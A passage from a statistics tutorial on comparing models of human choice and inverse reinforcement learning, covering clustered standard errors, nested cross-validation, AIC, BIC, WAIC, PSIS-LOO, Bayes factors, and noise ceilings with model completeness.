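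A repeat of the comparison used a survey in which 2,147 people each made six choices about COVID-19 vaccines. On people whose answers were not used for fitting, the mixed model scored −1.284 per choice, only slightly better than the simpler model's −1.301, although it fit the fitting data better by 1,475 nats. Using each respondent's first five answers to predict the sixth improved the mixed model's score from −1.315 to −1.080. Everyone answered the same question last, so this result may not apply to other questions.

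### How many independent observations there are

Suppose a new model assigns 10,000 test actions, 500 from each of 20 people, a total log probability 200 nats higher than an old model does. If the differences between the two models' log probabilities for each action are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the total is 0.5 × √10,000 = 50. The gain is then 4 standard errors, which looks conclusive.

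Now suppose the analyst adds up the differences within each person, and the 20 totals average 10 nats with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the overall total is 30 × √20 = 134 nats, so the gain of 200 nats is only about 1.5 standard errors. A 95% interval runs from roughly −80 to 480 nats. The gain may come from a few people whom the model fits very well.

Statisticians call the second figure a clustered standard error. If actions were independent, the per-person totals would have a standard deviation of about 11. A correlation of just 0.012 between the gains on any two actions by the same person raises it to 30, and a correlation that small is too small to notice by looking at pairs of actions. Under that correlation, recording 2,000 actions per person instead of 500 raises the expected result only from 1.5 to 1.6 standard errors, while doubling the number of people raises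 it to 2.1.

Baygin and colleagues likewise point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 subjects count as 30 units for any claim about new subjects. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) also suggests that the number of groups is likely to matter most when each group gets one joint score. If each observation is scored separately, the paper suggests that what matters most is likely to depend on how much the groups differ, and it recommends more research.

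The right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these 20 drivers, trips may serve as the units. If it is about new maps, the maps matter as well as the people, and the highway test by Kim and colleagues has only four withheld scenarios. The spread of scores across cross-validation folds cannot replace a standard error, because the folds share fitting data. For this reason, Hess and van Cranenburgh do not run significance tests on their cross-validation results.

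### Tuning and repeated use of the test set

Analysts also use predictive scores to choose model settings, such as how heavily to penalize large weights or how many types of people to allow. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good* (2026) studies games in which players contribute to a common pot. It compares models with different numbers of intentions by their test log-likelihood over five folds and ten repetitions, and selects the model with two. This is a sensible way to choose, but the winning model's score tends to overestimate its future performance, because luck helps determine which model wins.

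Nested validation uses separate data to choose the settings and to test the model. The analyst withholds an outer fold, divides the remaining data into inner folds, and uses only these to choose the settings. The analyst then refits the model to all the remaining data with the chosen settings, tests its predictions on the outer fold, and repeats this for each outer fold. With five outer folds, four inner folds and ten candidate settings, this takes 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 fits, which is a lot of computation when every fit involves solving a planning problem many times.

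The inner folds should withhold the same kind of unit as the outer folds. Kim and colleagues tested on new maps but tuned one component on a random 20% of individual transitions from the fitting maps. The final score is still valid, but tuning this way can favor settings that do less well on new maps. The risk was probably small here, since they used that split only to rule out settings that did no better than a uniform mixture.

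Hess and van Cranenburgh disclose that they used the full sample, including people they later treated as strangers, to choose the number of types in their latent class models, which divide people into a few types. This leak should have helped those models, but the basic one still scored −0.443 on strangers, slightly worse than the multinomial logit's −0.440, so the leak does not undermine the paper's conclusion.

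A test set also becomes less reliable if the analyst keeps reusing it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that once earlier test results influence later models, those models are no longer independent of the test data. If the analyst in the 20-person example tried 20 unrelated and worthless changes to the model, and each estimated gain had a standard error of 134 nats, the best change would appear to gain about 250 nats on average. That is more than the 200 nats that looked conclusive when the analyst treated actions as independent.

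Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst check results against the test set without seeing it directly. If a result on the fitting data roughly matches the result on the test data, the algorithm only confirms the match. Otherwise it returns the test result with added noise. Its guarantee against overfitting to the test set weakens as the sample shrinks. The guarantee also assumes independent samples and quantities between 0 and 1, which excludes raw log scores. With 20 people, a more realistic safeguard is to set several aside until every modeling decision is final, and to report how many times anyone has scored a model on them.

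The table gives a split for each of several common research questions, and the units to use for the standard error when the claim extends beyond the people or places tested.

| Research question | What to withhold | Units for the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in the gaps of a recorded trip? | Single actions or short stretches | People |
| What will known people do on new trips in familiar places? | Whole trajectories, with separate scores by route overlap | People |
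| What will people do on a new map? | Whole environments | Environments and people |
| What will known people do next month? | Later periods, using each person's earlier choices | People, and periods if conditions vary |
| What will a stranger do? | Whole people, scoring each action without history | People |
| What will a stranger do after a few observed choices? | Whole people, scoring later actions given the first few | People |
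| What will a stranger do on a new map? | People and environments together | Environments and people |

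## Information criteria and approximate leave-one-out

Cross-validation refits the reward model for every fold, and each fit may involve solving a planning problem thousands of times. Information criteria estimate predictive performance from a single fit to all the data. They start from the log-likelihood of those data, which overestimates predictive performance because the weights were fitted to the same data, and subtract a correction.

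Most information criteria aim to estimate the expected log pointwise predictive density (elpd), which is the total log probability that the fitted model would give, on average, to a new dataset of the same size. Dividing the elpd by the number of actions gives the expected held-out log-likelihood per action. Betancourt derives many popular criteria as approximations to the elpd.

### AIC, BIC and the sample-size problem

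The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) need only the maximum log-likelihood, log L, the number of fitted parameters, m, and, for BIC, the number of observations, n:

AIC = −2 log L + 2m

BIC = −2 log L + m log n

Lower values are better for both criteria. Dividing AIC by −2 gives log L − m, an estimate of elpd for the best-fitting weights. The correction is m nats because the fitted weights' log likelihood is, on average, m/2 nats higher than that of the best possible weights on the data used for fitting, and m/2 lower on new data. This holds when the model is roughly right, the actions are independent given the model, and there are many actions per parameter. For a reward with five features and a free β, m is five rather than six, because the data determine only the product βθ.

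BIC instead approximates −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the weights. A lower BIC therefore indicates that the data make a model more probable than the alternative, but that model may predict slightly worse.

Suppose adding three features to a route model raises its maximum log-likelihood by 8 nats on 2,000 actions by 40 people. AIC changes by −16 + 6 = −10, which favors the new features. The change in BIC depends on whether each action or each person counts as an observation. If n is the number of actions, BIC changes by −16 + 3 log 2,000 = +6.8, which favors the original model. If n is the number of people, it changes by −16 + 3 log 40 = −4.9, which favors the new features.

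The term log n reflects how fast information about a parameter accumulates. If everyone has the same weights and actions are independent given those weights, every action adds information, and n is 2,000. If weights vary across people and the parameter is a population average, recording more trips by the same 40 people soon stops helping, and n is closer to 40. Many models contain both shared parameters and population averages.

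This reasoning doesn't fully settle the choice of n, because BIC drops all terms that stay constant as the data grow. With 50 actions per person, the two versions differ by 3 log 50 = 11.7 however many people join the study, so the difference is one of those constants. Choosing between the versions amounts to choosing a prior. BIC roughly matches a prior that carries as much information as one observation, and that prior is about seven times wider when the observation is an action rather than a person. An analyst whose conclusion changes with n should state a prior and compute the marginal likelihoods.

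AIC's formula doesn't include n, but correlated actions still affect it. When actions are independent, three useless features raise the log-likelihood by 1.5 nats on average. But people differ in their tastes, so one person's actions tend to push a shared weight in the same direction. If those pushes have a correlation of just 0.09, three useless features raise the log-likelihood by about 8 nats on average, which is as large as the entire gain in the example.

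### From posterior draws to WAIC and PSIS-LOO

Bayesian IRL produces a posterior distribution over rewards, and two further criteria use all of it. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, explain how to compute both from one fit. For a reward model the preparation goes as follows:

1. Draw J sets of reward weights, θ⁽¹⁾ to θ⁽ᴶ⁾, from the posterior.
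2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for each set to get its policy.
3. Record the probability that each policy gives to each observed action.

The sampling algorithm already solves the planning problem for every draw, so the analyst only has to save the probability of each action under each draw. With 4,000 draws and 2,000 actions, this gives a table of 8 million numbers, and everything below uses only that table.

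The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) starts from the log of each action's average probability and subtracts the variance of its log probability across draws:

elpd_WAIC = Σᵢ log( (1/J) Σⱼ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ⁽ʲ⁾) ) − Σᵢ Varⱼ( log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ⁽ʲ⁾) )

If an action's probability varies widely across the posterior draws, the data leave the weights that matter for it uncertain, and the correction is large. WAIC does not base this correction on a count of parameters, so redundant ones such as a separate β do not increase it.

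Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each action from a posterior fitted to all the others. Importance sampling approximates that posterior by reweighting the existing draws. The full posterior contains the factor π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ) for the action in question, and dividing by this factor removes the action's influence. Draw j therefore gets the weight wᵢⱼ = 1/π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ⁽ʲ⁾), and

elpd_LOO = Σᵢ log( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ⁽ʲ⁾) / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ )

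Suppose the fitting data include a left turn, and the posterior is split evenly between reward weights that give the turn a probability of 0.9 and others that give it 0.3. The average probability is 0.6 (log −0.51). The importance weights are the reciprocals of the two probabilities, 1.11 and 3.33, so leaving the turn out lowers the first set's share of the posterior to 25% and raises the second's to 75%. The leave-one-out probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45 (log −0.80). WAIC subtracts the variance of the log probability, 0.30, from −0.51 and gets nearly the same result, −0.81.

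The raw weights can be unstable, because a single draw that gives the observed action a tiny probability gets an enormous weight. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) stabilizes them. For each action, Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tails of distributions, to the largest 20% of the weights. They replace those weights with the values expected under the fitted curve, then cap every weight at J^(3/4) times the average, where J is the number of draws. *Deciding Between Competing Theories*, a textbook chapter on cognitive models, describes software that instead smooths about the 3√J largest weights, or about 190 of 4,000 draws.

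In a regression on radon levels in 919 houses, fitting the full model took 93 seconds, exact leave-one-out took more than 20 hours, and PSIS-LOO took less than 5 seconds. WAIC uses the same table of probabilities and was usually less accurate in the paper's examples, so there is little reason to prefer it.

### Reading the Pareto k diagnostic

The fitted curve's shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. Below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the approximation converges quickly. Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite and convergence is slower. Above 1, the mean does not exist either. Vehtari and colleagues found that the approximation works well up to about 0.7 and recommend other methods beyond that.

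A high k means that removing the action would change the posterior substantially. For example, if only one trip in the data crosses a toll bridge, that trip may largely determine the toll weight. The action could also be a recording error, or behavior to which the model assigns almost no probability.

When only a few actions have a high k, the analyst can refit the model without each one in turn and use the exact values. When Vehtari and colleagues did this in a leukemia survival study where one patient had a k above 1, the typical error of the total fell from 1.33 nats to 0.11. Taking the logarithm of the patients' white blood cell counts removed the problem without a refit, which suggests that the original model was misspecified. A comparable repair for a reward model is to mix a small share of random choice into the rationality model. With a 1% share spread evenly over five actions, every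 action has a probability of at least 0.002, so no raw weight can exceed 500.

### Why leaving out a person breaks the approximation

To estimate how well the model predicts new people's actions, the analyst has to leave out all of a person's actions at once. Each posterior draw's importance weight is then the inverse of the product of those actions' probabilities under that draw. If two draws differ in fit by 0.1 nats per action, they differ by 5 nats over 50 actions, so one weight is about 148 times the other and the estimate depends mostly on a few draws.

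Hierarchical models make this worse. Each draw contains a set of reward weights for every person, and that person's actions concentrate the weights in a small region. Without those actions, the weights could lie anywhere in the population distribution, and reweighting cannot recover regions that contain no draws.

There are three remedies. Refitting without each person in turn is exact and takes 40 fits in the example above. K-fold cross-validation by person takes about ten, and Vehtari and colleagues note that with ten or more folds, the bias from fitting to less data is usually small compared with the estimate's variance. Integrating out the person's reward weights takes the least computation. For each draw of the population parameters, the analyst averages the probability of the person's whole record over new reward weights drawn from the population distribution, and uses the inverse of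 this average as the importance weight. Removing the person then changes only the distribution of the population parameters, and one person in 40 rarely changes it much, though the analyst still has to check k. Since a policy depends only on the reward weights, the analyst can solve the planning problem once for each of a few thousand fixed sets of weights and reweight these sets for every draw.

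Some models cannot be tested on people left out of the fit. *Probabilistic Inference*, a study of how 16 people judged probabilities, fitted its models to 15 people at a time to predict the sixteenth. The version that estimated each person's parameters separately had no population distribution, so it made no prediction for a new person.

### The standard error of a difference

As with held-out scores, the standard error of a difference in elpd is calculated from the paired differences between the two models, totaled by person if the claim is about new people. The AIC estimate of the benefit from the three extra features is 5 nats, or an average of 0.125 per person. If the per-person differences have a standard deviation of only 1 nat, the standard error is √40 = 6.3, and the data do not show whether the features help. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* treats a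 difference as meaningful only if it exceeds both 4 nats and twice its standard error. The standard error is unreliable in small samples because a few extreme differences can dominate it and all the predictions share most of their fitting data.

Plotting the difference for each observation is often more informative than reporting the total. Vehtari and colleagues compared two models of whether households in Bangladesh would switch to a neighbor's well to avoid arsenic. The models had the same number of parameters, and one scored 16.4 nats higher, with a standard error of 4.4. The plot showed that the gap came from 10 to 15 households that had high arsenic levels but did not want to switch. In a route model, a similar plot might show that a new feature helps only on airport trips.

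### Picking the best of many models

When a model is chosen for having the best criterion value, that value overstates how well the model will predict, just as a test score does when it is used to choose a model. Suppose an analyst tests ten useless, unrelated features and keeps each one that lowers AIC. If actions are independent, each feature has a 16% chance of being kept, so the chance of keeping at least one is 82%. AIC estimates that a useless feature kept this way improves prediction by 0.8 nats on average, but it actually worsens prediction on new data by 1.8 nats. PSIS-LOO has the same problem because it behaves like AIC in large samples. With n = 2,000, BIC keeps at least one useless feature only about 6% of the time, but it also rejects more features with small real effects.

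Vehtari and colleagues therefore advise against using cross-validation or WAIC to choose one of many models. The analyst can instead keep all ten features and use a prior that pulls their weights toward zero.

### Bayes factors and the prior on reward weights

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. If the models have equal prior probabilities, it is also the ratio of their posterior probabilities. *Introduction to model comparison* distinguishes the Bayes factor, which evaluates predictions from the prior, from cross-validation, which evaluates predictions from the posterior. If a model has many parameters, every region of its prior that fits the data badly lowers its marginal likelihood.

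The penalty depends on the prior's width. Suppose the weight on scenery has an estimate of 0.3, a standard error of 0.1, and a normal prior centered on zero.

| Prior standard deviation | Estimated weight after including the prior | Bayes factor for including scenery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The odds change from 15 to 1 in favor of including scenery to more than 5 to 1 against, while the estimate hardly changes. Leave-one-out favors including scenery by about 3.5 nats in all three cases, because the other actions already determine the weight.

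In a reward model, the prior on the weights is also a prior on how consistently people choose, because only the product βθ affects behavior. If two roads are equal except that their scenery differs by 1, a prior standard deviation of 5 implies a 56% chance that drivers take the same road more than 95% of the time. Simulating choices from the prior reveals such assumptions. The same standard deviation also implies very different behavior for a weight per minute than for a weight per second.

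*Model evaluation*, a textbook chapter, shows how far the two approaches can diverge. It fits three utility functions to one person's 78 choices about dividing money with someone else. Starting from equal prior probabilities, the posterior probabilities are 0.77 for pure selfishness, 0.16 for a linear concern for the other's payoff, and 0.07 for aversion to inequality. On ten held-out choices, the models' total scores are −6.32, −6.25 and −6.30 respectively, while guessing would score −6.93. The chapter averages log probabilities over the posterior, so these are not quite elpd estimates, but the models evidently predict about equally well. Selfishness has the highest posterior probability mainly because it predicts about as well as the others without their extra parameters.

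### The dispute over leave-one-out

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, argue that leave-one-out can never strongly support a simple model that is true. One of their examples amounts to a driver who takes each of two roads exactly half the time. The simple model fixes the probability at 1/2, and the complex one estimates it. As the number of actions n grows, the complex model's disadvantage per action shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so its total disadvantage levels off at 1 nat. This gives the simple model a weight of 0.731 even with unlimited data. AIC also penalizes the extra parameter by 1 nat, whereas BIC penalizes it by half of log n, which is 3.8 nats at 2,000 actions and keeps growing. Under some priors, adding evenly split data lowers the simple model's leave-one-out weight.

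In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reply that the true model is almost never among the candidates. They also reject the weights used in the criticism, which ignore uncertainty about future data. They recommend stacking instead, which chooses the mixture of models whose combined predictions have the best leave-one-out score. In an example where every observation is the same, stacking gives the simple model all the weight at any sample size. More fundamentally, they see little difference between saying the probability is 1/2 and estimating it as very nearly 1/2. They concede that cross-validation is poor at separating models with small differences, and that the usual variance estimate tends to be too low.

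Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, reply that psychologists want to explain behavior, and that prediction is only a means to explanation. They argue that Bayes factors do not require a true model, because the probabilities only rank the candidates. They also point out that dividing one parameter's range into three "models" leaves Bayesian averaging unchanged if the priors match, whereas stacking depends on what the analyst labels a model.

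Other fields have not settled the question either. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the best approximation and that leave-one-out is better.

Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that a leave-one-out tie between reward models with and without scenery cannot establish that drivers ignore it, because a small but real weight would produce the same tie. But a Bayes factor for a weight of exactly zero depends heavily on the prior. Reporting the posterior for the weight in practical units is often more useful. If drivers would almost certainly add less than ten seconds to a trip to take a scenic road, a traffic planner can ignore scenery whether or not its weight is exactly zero.

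### Correct order constraints earn almost no credit

A theory may specify only the order of the weights, for example that a minute of walking is worse than a minute of waiting, which is worse than a minute of riding. If the data clearly support this order, adding it as a constraint barely changes the posterior or the predictions. Haaf, in *How useful is posterior-predictive model assessment*, therefore finds that WAIC and leave-one-out give the constrained model no advantage. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* works through three examples in which WAIC misleads for this reason. With few demonstrations, the constraint can still improve predictions by ruling out implausible weights, and leave-one-out will detect that improvement.

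AIC has the same limitation. *Objective Bayesian Comparison of Constrained Analysis of Variance Models* (2014) notes that an inequality constraint leaves the number of parameters unchanged, and describes modified criteria that adjust the penalty. *BIC extensions for order-constrained model selection* (2018) finds that a version of BIC based on the usual one-observation prior also ends up giving equal support to a true order constraint and the unconstrained model, and gets better results with a different prior.

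Bayes factors do reward the constraint, and they are easy to compute here. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* counts how many draws from the unconstrained model's prior and posterior satisfy the constraint. Three weights have six possible orders, so if the prior treats the weights alike, 1/6 of its draws have the order the theory predicts. If 99% of posterior draws have that order, the Bayes factor over the unconstrained model is 0.99/(1/6) = 5.9, close to the maximum of 6. The prior share is 1/6 however wide the prior is, so this method largely avoids the sensitivity to prior width that affects tests of whether a weight is zero.

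Leave-one-out can also help if the rival model allows only the other five orders. That model must then predict from weights in those orders, and it predicts worse if the data contradict them. Haaf objects that this forces researchers to test models that may have no theoretical meaning.

### Choosing a tool

AIC suits quick comparisons of a few models fitted by maximum likelihood, when actions greatly outnumber parameters and people differ little. When a posterior is available, PSIS-LOO is the better default for predicting new actions by people already in the data, provided the k values are low and the actions are independent given the model. Claims about new people need K-fold cross-validation by person or integration over person effects. A Bayes factor directly addresses whether a weight is zero or a theory has the order right, but for a zero weight the analyst should report it under several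 defensible priors. BIC is a rough substitute when the sign of the BIC difference doesn't depend on n. For a neural-network reward, the number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility and reliable posterior draws are hard to get, so withholding data and refitting usually has no good substitute.

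## Estimating how predictable human choices are

Held-out scores and information criteria rank models against each other, but they don't measure how much better a model could get. A route model that scores −0.50 nats per action may have missed almost half of what is predictable in the data or hardly any of it, because the same driver doesn't always make the same choice in the same situation. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variation. The most direct way to estimate it is to observe people facing the same situation more than once.

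### The ceiling for a choice between two roads

Suppose that in a given recorded state a driver takes the bridge with probability p and the tunnel otherwise. The best a model can do is to know p. If it always names the likelier road, its accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. If it predicts the bridge with probability p, its expected log score is

p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is minus the entropy of the choice. At p = 0.9 the two ceilings are 90% and −0.325 nats, and at p = 0.5 they are 50% and −0.693. For a whole test set, the ceiling is the average of these values over the test states. The same limit holds for any number of options: as *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) puts it, a model's log-likelihood can never exceed the negative entropy of the data.

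The highest expected log-likelihood a model can reach depends on which variables the state includes. For a driver who takes the bridge on 70% of mornings and the tunnel on the rest, this ceiling is −0.611 nats per choice. If the driver takes the tunnel exactly when it rains, adding the weather to the state raises the ceiling to zero.

### What agreement between repeats reveals

Analysts rarely know p, but they can present each choice twice and count how often the two answers match. If the answers are independent, they match with probability

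p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Suppose two independent answers to the same two-option problem match 75% of the time. If one option is chosen with the same probability p in every problem, then p(1 − p) = 0.125 and the likelier option has probability 0.854, so the highest expected accuracy is 85.4%. The answers would also match 75% of the time if people were certain in half the problems and flipped a coin in the other half, but then the highest expected accuracy would be 75%.

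| | Probability 0.854 in every problem | Half certain, half coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers match | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy ceiling | 85.4% | 75% |
| Log score ceiling | −0.416 | −0.347 |
| Three answers all match | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Four answers split two and two | 9.4% | 18.8% |

The first case has the higher accuracy ceiling, and the second has the higher log score ceiling. Any other mixture of binary problems with 75% agreement has ceilings between these values, because the best accuracy and the entropy are both concave functions of a problem's agreement rate. Presenting each problem a third time doesn't narrow the range of possible ceilings if the analyst only counts matches. Presenting it a fourth time does, because even splits are twice as common in the second case.

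Real choices probably fall between fully predictable and random. In *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, observers made the same comparisons of their own confidence five times. They were consistent overall but less so when the two options were nearly equal, as the softmax rule implies.

Some studies, such as *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, treat a person's agreement with themselves as an upper bound on a model's agreement with them. In that paper's "double-pass" test, five observers judged the same 1,000 stimuli twice. The self-agreement bound is too low for a model that always predicts the more likely answer. In the first column of the table, such a model would match 85.4% of a person's answers, although the person repeats only 75% of them. A model that equals self-agreement may therefore still have room to improve.

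### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a model's completeness as the share of the gap between a naive baseline and the ceiling that the model closes. For log scores,

completeness = (model − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If a model scores −0.50 and a coin-flip baseline scores −0.693, the model is 0.193/0.277 = 70% complete with a ceiling of −0.416, but 0.193/0.347 = 56% complete with a ceiling of −0.347. Both ceilings are consistent with 75% agreement, so the model's score and the agreement rate are not enough to determine how complete the model is.

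Completeness also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is fixed action frequencies scoring −0.55 instead of the coin flip, completeness falls from 70% to 0.05/0.134 = 37%. A report should name the baseline along with the percentage.

If a model is far from complete, a better reward or rationality model could improve predictions from the same recorded state. If the model is nearly complete but still predicts poorly, the analyst has to record additional variables.

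### Too few repeats make people look predictable

Estimating the ceiling by putting the observed frequencies into the entropy formula gives a value that is too high on average, especially with few repeats. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose either of two options, and the analyst observes the choice twice. The estimated entropy is 0 if the answers match and 0.693 nats if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.347, half the true value. The estimated ceiling, which is the negative of the estimated entropy, averages −0.577 with five repeats and −0.667 with twenty, still above the true −0.693.

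With n repeats of a binary choice, the estimate overstates how predictable the choices are by about 1/(2n) nats per action, unless the choice probability p is close to 0 or 1. This is the overfitting that AIC corrects for, because each problem's choice frequency is a fitted parameter.

The Miller–Madow correction adds 1/(2n) to the estimated entropy of each problem in which both options occurred. It works well with many repeats, but with two repeats of a coin flip it raises the average estimate only from 0.347 to 0.472. Alternatively, one can predict each answer from the other answers to the same problem, with smoothing so that an option absent from those other answers does not get probability zero. This gives a ceiling that is too low, because the frequencies are noisy. Together, the two estimates roughly bracket the true ceiling.

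### Memory and learning between repeats

The agreement formula assumes that the second answer is an independent draw with the same p, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it. Suppose they copy their first answer on 20% of repeats, and the two answers match on 75% of all repeats. Without the copied answers, agreement would be (0.75 − 0.20)/0.80 = 69%. If every problem has the same p, that agreement implies p = 0.806 and a ceiling of −0.492, compared with −0.416 before the correction. The model that scores −0.50 is then 96% complete rather than 70%.

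Learning usually has the opposite effect. If a driver discovers between the two passes that the tunnel is quicker, her answers disagree more often than if both passes had come before the discovery or both after it. The estimated ceiling is then too low for a model whose state records her experience.

A long gap between passes, filled with other tasks, weakens memory of earlier choices but gives preferences more time to change. With three or more passes, the analyst can check whether agreement falls as the gap grows, which would suggest that people are remembering their earlier choices or that their preferences are changing. With two passes, switches from bridge to tunnel should be about as common as switches back if nothing has changed. A clear imbalance shows that something changed, although individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

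### One driver or many

In many datasets, each question is repeated only across people, and each person answers it once. Hess and van Cranenburgh give an example with two equally common types of people, who choose the first option with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The between-person ceiling, for a model with no information about the individual, is −0.693. The within-person ceiling, for a model given each person's type, is −0.325. The between-person ceiling suits a reward with one set of weights for everybody, and the within-person ceiling suits a reward with individual weights.

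In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, people who took the same test twice agreed strongly with their own earlier answers, with a median kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85. Agreement between people was slightly lower, and one vision model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. A model can do this by giving the most popular answer, without any special insight into individuals.

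Ceilings estimated by comparing people have the same two biases as ceilings estimated from repeated choices. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains that comparing each person with the group average gives too high a ceiling if the average includes that person and too low a ceiling if it doesn't. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) leaves each person out when estimating the ceiling for 1,000 questions about which of three items is the odd one out, each answered by about 30 people. It predicts that each person will give the most common answer among the others, and splits the credit when there is a tie.

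Suppose 60% of a population prefers the bridge, and the analyst asks 30 drivers. The true accuracy ceiling is 60%. Predicting each driver's choice from the majority of the other 29 gives an estimate of about 57% on average, because that majority sometimes differs from the population's. Using the majority of all 30 gives about 61%. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) reports a similar pair of bounds, and its upper bound comes from the best possible single pattern of responses. Neither bound limits a model that uses the person's own earlier choices.

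### Ceilings for lotteries, games and imagined coin flips

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) used a lookup table to estimate ceilings on predictive accuracy in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, an earlier version of the completeness paper. The table has one row for each situation and predicts the average or most common response to that situation in the fitting data. They measured its error on held-out responses with tenfold cross-validation.

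The first dataset holds 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students, who stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as each lottery. Predicting the lottery's expected value gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and value money nonlinearly, reduced this to 67.38, and the lookup table reduced it to 65.58. Prospect theory was therefore 95% complete (92% in the paper's 2021 version), even though about 63% of the baseline error was unavoidable.

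The ceiling on predictability rose when the researchers recorded more about each student. They sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and built a separate table for each group. These tables had an error of 55.45 on the other 45 lotteries. This error is only roughly comparable with the one in the first comparison, because the test lotteries and students were different.

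The second dataset covers first attempts at games in which two players each choose one of three actions. The model is a cognitive hierarchy, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, and each assumes that the others reason fewer steps. The table gives the model's accuracy on three overlapping sets of these games. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Games | Cognitive hierarchy | Lookup table | Completeness |
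|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 51% | 59% | 68% |
| The best joint outcome requires an action the model never predicts | 56% | 66% | 67% |
| One action is much the best against a random opponent | 72% | 73% | 97% |

The model's accuracy is higher in the second row than in the first, but it captures about the same share of what is predictable in both. Its completeness in the last row shows how much an experimenter's choice of games can affect the result.

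The choice of score can also change how complete a model appears. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, scored predictions for 466 games by log-likelihood. The cognitive hierarchy model was only 44% complete, while a model of a Boltzmann-rational player who expects the opponent to move at random was 73% complete. Each model has one free parameter. Adding the cognitive hierarchy to the second model raised its completeness by only 0.2 percentage points.

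In the third dataset, people made up 21,975 strings of eight coin flips, and the task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always predicting heads with probability 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. The better of two psychological models got 0.2492 and the lookup table got 0.2441, so the model was 14% complete. The model's improvement of 0.0008 over the constant prediction is barely larger than its standard error of 0.0007.

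Even this ceiling is probably too low. Estimating a row's frequency from n strings adds about 0.25/n to the table's error. There were about 155 fitting strings per row, so the added error should be about 0.0016. Fudenberg and colleagues put it below 0.0001, but their results on smaller samples support the larger figure. With a tenth of the data, the table's error was 0.2592, worse than guessing, and subtracting 0.25/n leaves between 0.242 and 0.243 at every sample size they tried. If the lowest achievable error is about 0.2425, the model is 11% complete. The corresponding ceiling on the log score is about −0.678, close to a coin flip's −0.693.

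### When trajectories rarely revisit a state

A lookup table needs many responses per state, which recorded trips seldom provide. If the state includes the exact time, speed and traffic, no driver sees the same state twice.

Some states recur often, such as a busy junction that thousands of drivers pass at the same hour, or a common opening position in chess. An analyst can compute the model's completeness on those states by estimating the ceiling, the baseline and the model's score from them alone. The result doesn't carry over to rare states. Chess players may have memorized their opening moves, for example, which would make them more predictable in the opening than in the middle of a game.

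Researchers can also stage repeats. In a driving simulator, for example, they can return a driver to an earlier junction after several other trips, with the same traffic and the same time on the clock. The driver's repeated choices give a within-person ceiling on predictability for a few chosen states, though memory and learning can affect those choices.

Binning merges similar states so that each bin contains enough choices, but it discards information and so lowers the ceiling. In the coin-flip data, a table that recorded only the number of heads achieved 59% of the full table's improvement over guessing, and one that recorded only the last four of the seven flips achieved 36%. A model that uses finer details than the bins can exceed a ceiling estimated from them. For the same reason, agreement within a bin can understate how consistently people would choose in identical situations.

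The last option is to fit a very flexible model, such as a neural network. *A neural network walks into a lab* recommends this when the dataset is large and repeats are scarce. Apart from sampling error, the flexible model's held-out score is a lower bound on the ceiling, so completeness calculated from it is an upper bound. For example, Fudenberg and colleagues also tried an ensemble of decision trees on the games in the first row of the table, and its accuracy was 55%, compared with 59% for the lookup table. Using the ensemble's accuracy as the ceiling would have raised the cognitive hierarchy's estimated completeness from 68% to 81%.

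### Could the model have fitted anything?

High completeness is weak evidence for a theory that could have matched almost any behavior. A reward with a separate free constant for every road at every junction can reproduce any set of one-step choice frequencies, so it would be complete whatever drivers did. Cross-validation penalizes such a model when data are scarce, but the penalty disappears with enough data.

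Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in the published version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this with restrictiveness. The calculation uses invented behavior:

1. Decide which patterns of behavior are conceivable, for instance all those in which people prefer more money to less.
2. Draw many such patterns uniformly at random.
3. Fit the model to each pattern and record the remaining discrepancy. For action probabilities this can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
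4. Divide the average discrepancy by the baseline's average discrepancy on the same patterns.

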